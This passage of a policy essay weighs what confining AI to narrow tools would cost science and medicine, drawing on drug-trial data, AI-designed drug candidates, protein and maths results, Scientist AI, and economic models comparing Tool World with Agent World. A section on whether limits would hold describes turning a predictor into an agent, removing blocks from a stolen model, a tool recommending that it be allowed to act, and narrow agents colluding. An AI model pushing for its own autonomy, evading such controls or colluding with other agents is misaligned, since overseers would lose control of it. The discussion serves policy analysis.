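| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 months | $11.8 million | 68% | Predict which compounds are toxic, so that fewer need testing |
| Phase 1 | 17 months | $7.1 million | 60% | Supply safer compounds |
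| Phase 2 | 27 months | $21.0 million | 36% | Help choose better targets and suitable patients |
| Phase 3 | 26 months | $89.3 million | 66% | Help find suitable patients |
| FDA review | 16 months | $2.6 million | 88% | Check the data |

About one in twelve drug candidates that enter laboratory and animal tests (8.5 percent) reaches the market, compared with one in eight of those that reach Phase 1.

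Trials have become slower since the data in the table, where a drug takes about seven years from Phase 1 to approval. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), by the health-data company IQVIA, puts the median at 10 years in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that it was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024. So far, AI has not made the human stages faster across the industry.

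Part of the delay is administrative. Half of trials now need more than 16 months to enrol their patients, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026), and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials had grown by three months. During these gaps, companies recruit hospitals, agree contracts and plan the next study. A narrow tool can search medical records for suitable patients, but a general agent could also write to the hospitals and draft the contracts, so confining AI to narrow tools would lose some time.

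Companies can also save time without AI. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses a design that merges Phases 2 and 3 and takes 37 months, whereas running them in sequence typically takes 6.7 years. The merged design saves about as much time as instant discovery would.

### If discovery were instant and free

Suppose discovery takes four years, laboratory and animal tests take 2.6 years, and trials and review take 10. Patients then get the drug 16.6 years after work begins. If discovery were instant, they would wait 12.6 years, about a quarter less.

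The saving in money could be larger. Laboratory and animal tests account for only 7 percent of what a company spends on a successful drug. But companies also pay for these tests on all the candidates that fail, and they wait longest for a return on that money. Counting both effects, Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of an approved drug at $879 million and the tests' share at 40 percent. If the tests were free, the cost would fall to about $526 million, which would make more drugs worth developing.

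Better prediction could also raise the success rate in trials. Patients would then wait through fewer failures, though this would not speed up a drug that was going to succeed anyway. For a disease with no treatment, companies might start human trials of one new candidate a year. If each has a one in eight chance of success, the first to succeed is on average the eighth, which enters trials seven years after the first. The average wait is then 4 + 2.6 + 7 + 10 = 23.6 years.

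| What changes | Average wait for a drug that works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6 years |
| Phase 1 success rises from 60% to 75% | 22.0 years |
| Discovery becomes instant | 19.6 years |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 72% | 19.6 years |
| Instant discovery and doubled Phase 2 success | 15.6 years |
| Instant discovery and no failures at all | 12.6 years |

Doubling the Phase 2 success rate helps as much as making discovery instant, and doing both gets the drug to patients eight years sooner. Even if a tool never chose a bad candidate, patients would wait more than twelve years.

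These numbers depend on each candidate succeeding or failing independently. If all of them are based on the same wrong idea about the disease, the eighth will fail like the others, and a tool that found a better target could save decades. But if a disease already attracts ten new candidates a year, failures delay the first success by only a few months, and better prediction would mostly give patients a wider choice of drugs.

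A more effective drug can also have a shorter trial. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. At the same rate of recruitment, enrolment would take four months instead of 16. Regulators would still want the trial to be large and long enough to reveal uncommon side effects.

### Trials of drugs designed with AI

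No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease plaque psoriasis, which Takeda tested in two Phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks, 71 and 69 percent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 and 13 percent on placebo and 32 and 30 percent on an older pill, apremilast.

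In a third trial, with 606 patients, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5 percent of the patients who took it, compared with 13.9 percent for deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same protein (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The FDA is expected to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

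People disagree about how much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target that was already known. Its head of research says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The drug is good evidence that computation can find a better compound for a known target, but weaker evidence about AI in particular.

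AI had a larger part in rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the compound. Getting from the target to the compound took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That is promising, but each of the trial's four groups had only about 18 patients.

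A Phase 3 trial of rentosertib began in September 2026. It will give about 320 patients a year of treatment, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. AI saved Insilico perhaps two and a half years at the start of the process, but this trial alone will take about three years.

Generate Biomedicines has another candidate in Phase 3, GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma. The company used AI to make it bind tightly to its target and last longer in the body, so patients need an injection only every six months. Two trials of 786 patients each should report in late 2028 or early 2029.

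Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). *AI in Drug Discovery* lists the limited efficacy of Recursion's REC-994 as a setback.

Drugs developed with AI have done well in Phase 1 trials and about average in Phase 2. Over the latest three years, small companies' AI-enabled programmes had a Phase 1 success rate of 75 percent, well above that of similar companies without AI (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few drugs have finished Phase 3 to compare. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises an earlier count, in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 and 4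 of 10 passed Phase 2. A sample of ten is so small that the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a likely explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the compound is safe and how the body absorbs it and breaks it down. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. AI seems to have become good at designing compounds without yet being better at choosing targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that even the Phase 1 advantage may not be entirely due to AI, because most AI companies have worked on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

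In the example above, raising Phase 1 success from 60 to 75 percent brought the drug only 1.6 years closer. Raising Phase 2 success would help more, but it is unclear whether general agents would do that better than narrow tools. Candidates fail in Phase 2 largely because nobody understands the disease well enough, and the existing data limit how much more reasoning can help. An agent that designed and ran thousands of laboratory experiments might produce better data, though results in cells and mice often fail to predict how patients will respond.

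### Is the economy too small for radical medicine?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* that medical progress is limited more by industrial capacity than by research. Extending lifespans past 120, they think, would take more than better drugs. Doctors would need technologies such as molecular machines that repair cells, or the regrowth of whole tissues, and making these would require new materials, extremely precise factories and supply chains that don't exist. As in Barnett and Erdil's case for broad automation, they expect AI to help mainly by enlarging the economy. They call AI that only does medical research "necessary but insufficient".

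Their main example is the MRI scanner, which they argue no amount of medical research could have produced in 1925. Its magnet needs liquid helium, which industry could not yet supply reliably, and its detector needs sensitive radio electronics, which were still primitive. It also needs a computer to turn the signals into a picture, and computers that were both fast enough and affordable arrived only in the 1970s. Their other example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it did little for patients until the 1940s, when wartime investment made large-scale fermentation possible. The engineers who scaled up production used methods developed for making explosives, aviation fuel and rubber.

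The three run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI that automates software engineering. They say so openly, and the essay ends with a job advertisement. Mechanize would lose most of its market if governments confined AI to science, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

The examples show that medicine depends on other industries, but not that it depends on general agents, since people built the helium plants, computers and fermentation tanks without any AI. Penicillin needed a government willing to pay, and production grew within a few years once there was one.

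Research was also missing in both cases. Nobody had observed nuclear magnetic resonance, the effect that an MRI scanner measures, until the late 1930s, so people in 1925 would not have known what to build even if the economy had been much larger. Fleming never managed to purify penicillin, and a team at Oxford did not show that it cured infected mice until 1940. The experiment was cheap, and someone could have done it ten years earlier.

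The better argument for agents is that they could bring treatments sooner. At the long-run US growth rate of 2 percent a year, income per person takes 50 years to reach 2.7 times its starting level. If narrow tools raised growth to 2.5 percent, it would take 40 years. If agents raised it to 10 percent, which Jones and Tonetti's fast run approaches by 2040, it would take about 10. If a future treatment needs an economy 2.7 times as rich as today's, people would get it about 30 years later with tools than with agents. Governments could shorten the wait by investing directly in the industries the treatment depends on, as they did for penicillin, but only if they knew which industries those were.

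### Gains that need no new industries

Many medical gains are possible with existing industries. In 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid in use for some sixty years, cut deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by about a third. A narrow tool could search for more such uses of old drugs. Factories already make these drugs, and companies could skip much of the early testing because doctors already know the side effects.

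Vaccines also suit narrow tools. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it eleven months later. Testing was quick because governments paid for trials and factories in advance and ran stages in parallel. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare. A dementia trial can't gather cases that quickly, because the disease develops slowly.

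Narrow tools can also help with diagnosis. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which helps in places with X-ray machines but few radiologists. Such software would still be allowed if AI were strictly confined to narrow tools.

Getting people to take existing drugs is harder. More than a billion people have high blood pressure, and most don't have it under control, although the pills cost pennies a day. Patients need someone to measure their blood pressure, adjust the dose and remind them to come back. A protein model cannot do this. A chatbot, which the looser form of confinement would allow, could do some of it, and an agent could do more. Controlling blood pressure would be a large medical gain that needs no new industry, but strict confinement would lose much of it.

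### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in ten

Amodei is much more optimistic about research than Barnett and colleagues. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine "into 5-10 years", a tenfold speed-up. According to an extract on AI for Less Suffering, he thinks another doubling of life expectancy, to 150, would be "on trend" because it nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75.

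Amodei's ten-year estimate assumes AI with agentic capabilities (*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a summary of his essay), so it cannot be used to estimate what narrow tools would deliver. Like Barnett and colleagues, he runs a company that would lose a great deal from a ban on agents.

The forecast is easier to believe for discoveries than for treatments. A tenfold speed-up would cut the whole path from target to patient from 16.6 years to 20 months. The Covid vaccine was faster than that, but in the rentosertib trial each patient has to take the drug for a year before the result is known. If trials keep their present length, a drug discovered in the first year of Amodei's decade would not reach patients until after the decade ended.

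The doubling of life expectancy is also a poor guide to future gains. Much of the 20th-century rise came from saving children, who had most of their lives ahead of them. Curing a 75-year-old of cancer adds far fewer years. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing, which no treatment has yet done in people.

### What the added years are worth

American studies of medical treatments commonly value a year of healthy life at $100,000 to $150,000. Most of the world is poorer, so a more cautious figure is $40,000, roughly three times the average world income. If better medicine gave one more healthy year to each of the roughly 60 million people who die each year, the benefit would be worth $2.4 trillion a year, or about 2 percent of world output. At $100,000 per healthy year, it would be worth $6 trillion.

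Confinement reduces this benefit mainly by delaying it. Suppose narrow tools and agents find the same ordinary drugs, but agents shorten the trials from ten years to eight by doing the administrative work. If those drugs add one healthy year per person, the two-year delay from confinement loses 2 × 60 million, or 120 million, healthy years. At the cautious value, those years are worth about $5 trillion.

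Radical medicine could make the loss far larger. If it added ten healthy years per person, and narrow tools delivered it 30 years later than agents would, confinement would lose 18 billion healthy years (30 years × 60 million people a year × 10 healthy years), worth about six years of present world output. Discounting future benefits at 3 percent a year would roughly halve that. Longer lives would also change how much existential risk people should accept to get them.

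The 18 billion is 150 times the loss from slower trials, so even a 1 percent chance that agents would bring radical medicine forward by 30 years adds more to the expected loss than the delay to ordinary drugs does. The medical loss from confinement therefore depends mostly on how likely such treatments are and how much they require a larger economy, and trials of today's drugs provide little evidence on either.

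## Can AI do the science without being general?

A ban on general agents sacrifices the least benefit if narrow tools do science just as well. If the best scientific AI turns out to be general, a ban would prevent discoveries as well as the ordinary work agents would have done.

### Why agents might be better at science

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools at thinking as well as acting. By a tool he means an AI that only predicts, classifies or answers, while people approve and carry out every action. An agent can always choose to only answer, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever an action helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile. The argument doesn't show how large the advantage is.

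An AI that chooses its own data can need far fewer tests. Suppose a compound becomes toxic at some dose below 1,000 milligrams, and a laboratory wants to find that dose to the nearest milligram. If each test gives a clear yes or no, the laboratory can find the dose in ten tests by always testing the midpoint of the remaining range, because each test halves the range. Testing random doses would take a thousand tests or more. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind and lists other choices that improve an AI's performance, such as which parts of its input to examine and how long to compute.

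Most of these choices don't require a general agent. A narrow program can select the next dose, and a technician can test it. Gwern's list of actions includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network focuses on part of its input, which AlphaFold uses. He also points to AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human players' moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. It learned by acting, but only on a simulated board, and it learned only Go. A law could allow that much autonomy and still forbid generality. Gwern lists an opposing view from Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that narrow systems would win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

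With a tool, a person also has to choose each next step, and Gwern gives this delay as another reason why agents will outcompete tools. The delay matters little in a biology laboratory. If each experiment takes six weeks and a scientist needs two days to choose the next one, an agent that chose instantly would save less than 5 percent of the time. But if the experiment is a ten-minute computer run and the scientist needs an hour, the agent would make the work seven times as fast.

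### The rest of a scientist's job

Erdil and Barnett make a different argument for generality in their Epoch AI article. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US survey of occupations, and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone (language, logic, mathematics and code). Those six include only one of the five most important tasks. The other eight include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, running electron microscopes and directing long studies. Erdil and Barnett also had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work needs physical presence or complex computer use.

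To do a scientist's whole job, an AI would have to coordinate with colleagues, operate software and equipment, and keep a project going for months. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect most other jobs to be automated first. That seems right, but a narrow tool wouldn't have to do the whole job, because people would still prepare the samples.

The six reasoning tasks are also a poor guide to what narrow tools can do. The tasks are to standardise drug doses and procedures, teach, write articles, write grant applications, confer with health departments and advise physicians, and a chatbot could help with all of them. A protein model such as AlphaFold could help with none, but it can replace months of laboratory work on a single protein, a benefit that a list of people's tasks barely reflects.

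The list suggests what researchers would lose if the law forbade chatbots too. Suppose that all 14 tasks cost the same, AI did the six instantly and for free, and laboratories spent the savings on the other eight. In Benjamin Jones's model, research would then be 3.1 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 2.2 times as fast at σ = 0.3. Strict confinement would give up that gain, while the looser form, which allows question-answering models, would keep most of it.

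### Hurricanes, proteins and prime numbers

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a narrow tool, and it is among the best at forecasting hurricanes. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools, and the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported that it had beaten the center's official forecasts of storms' paths that season, by up to 30 percent at five days. People still issue the official forecasts, and a general agent might help them write warnings, but there is no sign that it would predict storms better. Weather suits narrow AI because agencies have decades of measurements and can score every forecast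 within days.

General models are catching up in protein design. RFdiffusion, a specialised program, proposes three-dimensional shapes for new proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. For one target, the model proposed how the new protein and the target might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore suitable shapes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 designs for five targets, and 35 of the designs bound. The successes were uneven, with 18 for one target and one for another, according to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

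| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| New proteins that bound their target in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised models helping) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original study) |
| Building a protein around a required feature, on a computer | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold, on a computer | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
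| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein, on a computer | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The two laboratory rates come from different studies, so the comparison is rough. Specialised models also supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and helped choose which designs to test. The computer results may overstate the general models' ability, because these models could have seen some of the test material in training. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion at building around a required feature, and only OpenAI's newer internal model beat RFdiffusion. The general models were also weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's speciality.

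A narrow system could therefore have done much of this work, and banning general models today would reduce the quality of protein designs only slightly. That could change within one or two generations of models.

General models also help people build narrow ones, so banning general models would slow the development of the permitted tools too. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, a specialised protein model, from a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o, according to a company statement quoted in the discussion thread *Accelerating life sciences research*. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a general model could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein-design workflows.

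The best evidence for generality comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he found it with Claude, the company's general model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

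A specialised prover might have found the proof too, since Lean can check a proof whatever kind of system wrote it. But Claude could follow a mathematician's suggestions in ordinary language and write a very large amount of code. A prover with those abilities and a wide knowledge of mathematics would be close to a general model. Of the three fields, mathematics looks most likely to lose discoveries under strict confinement. A milder rule might keep them, because a model could prove theorems by running Lean on an isolated computer, with no way to send messages or spend money.

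### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. The paper's proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no such preferences, and its only action would be to report a probability.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Theories get more weight if they fit the data and are short. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight. The system then averages the predictions of all plausible theories. If two theories are equally probable, and one gives a 90 percent chance that a compound damages the liver while the other gives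 10 percent, the system's estimate is 50 percent. A system that settled on one theory would be far too confident.

Scientist AI plans research by looking for the experiment whose result would best distinguish between the theories. Measuring how well the compound dissolves would be useless if both theories predicted the same result, but testing it on liver cells might show which theory is right. People run the experiment, add the result to the data and ask the AI for the next experiment. This answers part of Gwern's argument, because the AI chooses which data to collect without acting on the world itself.

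*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could avoid creating hidden goals. If someone writes on a web page that aspirin prevents cancer, the training data record only that this author wrote it on a certain date. The predictor estimates separately whether the claim is true. Training rewards the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after people read its answers. Otherwise it might learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict. A guardrail also withholds any answer that would raise the odds of a specified harm too far.

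Bengio and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that R and C are small but have not measured either. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes.

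Scientist AI is still being built, and no results yet show how good it would be at science. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that relabels the data but doesn't supply a working method. Bengio launched LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing the system, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reports that Canada and Germany have since promised up to $300 million. LawZero has also received computing resources from NVIDIA to train and test core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

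The Logic reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for other companies' models, and that a wholly new model would come "maybe at the end". *AI Safety* (2026) describes such a guardrail, in which Scientist AI would forecast the consequences of an agent's proposal, such as installing a software patch. A guardrail like this would make general agents safer to use, so it is as much an alternative to confinement as a form of it.

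It is also uncertain whether an AI trained this way could match today's best models. Bengio and colleagues, like Gwern, use AlphaGo as an example, but they credit its success to the practice games it could generate from the rules. They hope a good world model will supply practice data for science in the same way. But nobody has a complete set of rules for a human cell, whereas the rules of Go fit on a page. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody has tried these methods at the scale of the leading models.

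If the design works, scientists in every field would still have an AI that proposes hypotheses, makes forecasts and chooses experiments. The AI wouldn't carry out the experiments, and relying on people to do so would slow the work wherever experiments are quick.

### Agents for research only

Bengio and colleagues also think that some narrow agents might be safe enough to use, such as one that operates a drug-discovery robot. Developers could train it only on data for that job and let it control only the robot. It could run experiments overnight, but it would miss ideas from outside its field. Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow agents might collude.

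A general agent licensed for research would keep nearly all of AI's benefit to science, but its other abilities could be dangerous. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can work directly in specialist scientific software, inspecting data and exploring results. It also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so a laboratory that used it for research would also have a powerful hacking tool.

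Such a licence could require a person to approve each experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that examples of the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis are still often anecdotal. In the cycle Zitnik envisions, scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI reviews the hypotheses and records which results bear on each one. Where experiments take weeks, requiring approval would add little delay.

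### Whether the limits would hold

A user can turn a question-answering model into an agent with a fairly simple program. The program prompts the model to predict what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carries out that action, feeds the result back and repeats. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could do this with Scientist AI, and their later guarantee does not cover agents built on the predictor or deliberate misuse. They propose security measures, laws and using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests. A developer can enforce such blocks on its own computers, but someone who steals the model can remove them.

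A tool might even recommend the change. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes asking an AI for the best plan that uses its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. People may also stop checking properly. Gwern says that in "advanced chess", where people and computers play as a team, grandmasters initially chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of the human player's mistakes.

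Limits on a model's subject matter are harder to get around. Wrapping the same kind of program around DeepMind's hurricane model would only produce more hurricane forecasts. A protein model connected to a robotic laboratory would become an agent, but only for making proteins, though some proteins are dangerous.

| Design | What science keeps | What science loses | If a user adds software that acts |
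|---|---|---|---|
| Single-domain model | Predictions in one field | Help with reading, coding and planning | It can act only in that field |
| Scientist AI | Hypotheses, forecasts and choice of experiments in all fields | Labour, and speed where experiments are quick | It becomes a general agent unless the guardrail holds |
| Narrow research agent | Automated experiments in one field | Ideas from other fields | It already acts, but lacks the knowledge for most other work |
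| General agent with a research licence | Nearly everything | Some time spent on approvals | It is already a general agent, and only the licence and access controls confine it |

A regulator can't rely on a perfect test for dangerous agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program for labelling agents safe or unsafe will get some of them wrong. Someone can always build an agent that runs the program on itself and does the opposite of what the program predicts.

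The proof doesn't rule out cautious licensing. A test that called every agent unsafe would be wrong about the agent in the proof, but only because that agent would behave safely when called unsafe. Regulators could approve only systems whose access they can physically limit, such as a prover on an isolated computer. They would reject some safe and useful systems, and science would lose what those systems could have discovered.

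## How large is the loss in a model that compares AI tools with AI agents?

Jones and Tonetti's models estimate what automation adds to the economy but do not simulate a ban on agents. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, by RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2025), comes much closer by simulating the same economy twice from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI can only assist people, while in Agent World it can also replace them. On average, the economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World, and by 2045 it is 3.55 times as large.

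This is the most direct estimate available of the output confinement would give up. Sytsma presents the two worlds as the extremes of the range of possible outcomes and forecasts neither. The study's donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tool AI. RAND says donors do not influence its findings, and most of the model's assumptions favour agents rather than tools.

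### Output, AI workers and ideas

In Tool World, output Y depends on physical capital K, technology A and the number of human workers H:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

One percent more capital raises output by 0.35 percent, and one percent more technology or labour raises it by 0.65 percent. Agent World adds a number of AI agents, N, to the human workers:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Here ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do, which Sytsma sets between 1 and 10. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person, and he allows that it may be about twice as productive per hour, or slightly more. If there were nine agents for every worker, each as productive as a person, effective labour would be ten times as large, and output would be 10^0.65 (about 4.5) times as large before firms added any capital.

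The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware, C:

N = χ × C

The factor χ (chi) is the number of full-time agents that one unit of hardware can support. In the model, society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output on new hardware each year. The price of hardware falls by 15 percent a year, so by 2045 it is about 4 percent of the 2025 price. χ starts to rise as hardware gets cheaper from a take-off date between 2026 and 2030, which is a simple way to represent agents that build or improve other agents. By 2045, χ is 1.4 to 26 times its starting value.

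Technology comes from research. Its yearly increase is

increase in A = λ × R × A^0.45

where R is research effort and λ is a constant that makes technology grow by 0.9 percent a year at first. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to R × A^(−0.55). Each time technology doubles, it therefore takes about 46 percent more research to keep it growing at the same rate.

In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10 and 90 percent more productive, so R is at most 1.9 times what people would achieve alone. In Agent World, R is the number of human and AI researchers combined, with each AI researcher counted as 1 to 20 people.

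Tool World therefore forbids AI from producing goods and services, doing research on its own or multiplying. It also leaves out AI that helps workers outside research, which many supporters of tool AI would allow. Its equation for output contains no AI, so tools can raise output only by helping researchers. If a chatbot let a lawyer draft twice as many contracts, output in the model would not change. Sytsma describes Tool World as a continuation of today's assistive AI, but his equations come closer to strict confinement to science. The model overstates the loss from a looser confinement that allows chatbots.

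### The results of 1,000 simulations

Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time with a random combination of values from his ranges. The baseline is an economy with no AI contribution.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045, compared with no AI | Average output in 2045, compared with Tool World |
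|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 | – |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 | 3.55 |

After 20 years, tools have made the economy only 3 percent larger, about as much as Jones and Tonetti's slow run adds by 2040. In most runs, the gap between Agent World and Tool World begins to widen within 10 to 15 years.

The average ratio of 3.55 overstates the difference in a typical run. Sytsma reports a median growth gap of 2.6 percentage points, and an economy that grows 4.6 percent a year instead of 2.0 percent is only 1.65 times as large after 20 years. Even the average growth rates, 5.8 and 2.0 percent, compound to a ratio of 2.1. The average ratio is higher because Agent World ends up larger by several orders of magnitude in a few runs. For example, if the ratio were 1.65 in 999 runs and 1,900 in one, the average would be 3.55.

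In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grows faster, by around 0.1 points a year. Sytsma attributes this to agents being inefficient and short of computing power. Another reason seems to be that human researchers in Agent World get no help from tools in the equations, so Agent World has less research than Tool World when there are few agents. A country that permitted agents would presumably keep using tools too, so these runs are not evidence that banning agents could raise output.

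Sytsma also used a random forest, a statistical method that predicts each run's result from its inputs, to find which inputs matter most. The most important is χ, the number of agents per unit of hardware, followed by investment in computing and the productivity of AI researchers.

The size of the loss depends more on χ than on any other number, but nobody can yet measure χ, so its range is mostly guesswork. The unit of hardware is a petaflop-day, the computation that a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations a second. An agent needs 100 petaflop-days at the top of the range and 100,000 at the bottom. Sytsma uses an estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain, which comes to about 87 petaflop-days over a working year. So the most efficient agents in the model use roughly as much computation as a human brain does in that time, and the least efficient use a thousand times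 more.

Investment is easier to check. The lower limit of 0.3 percent of output was based on spending in 2025 and is already out of date. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings at 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from a stable average of 1.3 percent between 2009 and 2024. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that the AI build-out alone, including buildings and power supply, will average about 3.6 percent of GDP from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share of the economy than the American railway boom took, but it is below the middle of the model's range, which is about 5 percent. The runs with the least investment now look unlikely, as do those near 10 percent.

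### When agents do most of the research

Growth in Agent World seems to jump once agents dominate research. In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, they add little to growth. Where they make up 90 percent or more, Agent World's annual growth rate is more than 30 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. (Elsewhere the study gives the gap as more than 25 points, or more than 15.) Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may bring only a fraction of the benefit, because new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates and only a very large number of AI researchers can overcome this.

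Much of the jump comes from measuring agents by their share of researchers. At 10 percent, there is one agent for every nine people. At 50 percent there is one for each person, at 90 percent nine, and at 99.9 percent 999. The top group therefore combines economies with very different numbers of agents per person, so growth could rise smoothly with the number of agents and still appear to leap at 90 percent.

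The comparison is also between different runs, and those with the highest share of AI researchers are mostly the ones where hardware supports many agents cheaply. These economies also have huge numbers of agents in ordinary jobs, so the results don't show what would happen if a country allowed agents in its laboratories but nowhere else.

### How much compensation tools would need

Sytsma then asks how large Tool World's other benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be to make up for the lost output. For each run, he adds up 20 years of output and discounts later years by 8 percent a year. He then finds each world's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed total that a planner would consider as good as the uncertain one. The compensation b is the percentage by which Tool World's output would have to rise to make the two worlds equally attractive:

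1 + b = certainty equivalent of Agent World / certainty equivalent of Tool World

(The study prints this fraction upside down, which would make the compensation negative.)

| Planner's risk aversion | Compensation, in years of 2025 output | Compensation, as a share of Tool World's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (low) | 2.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 14% |
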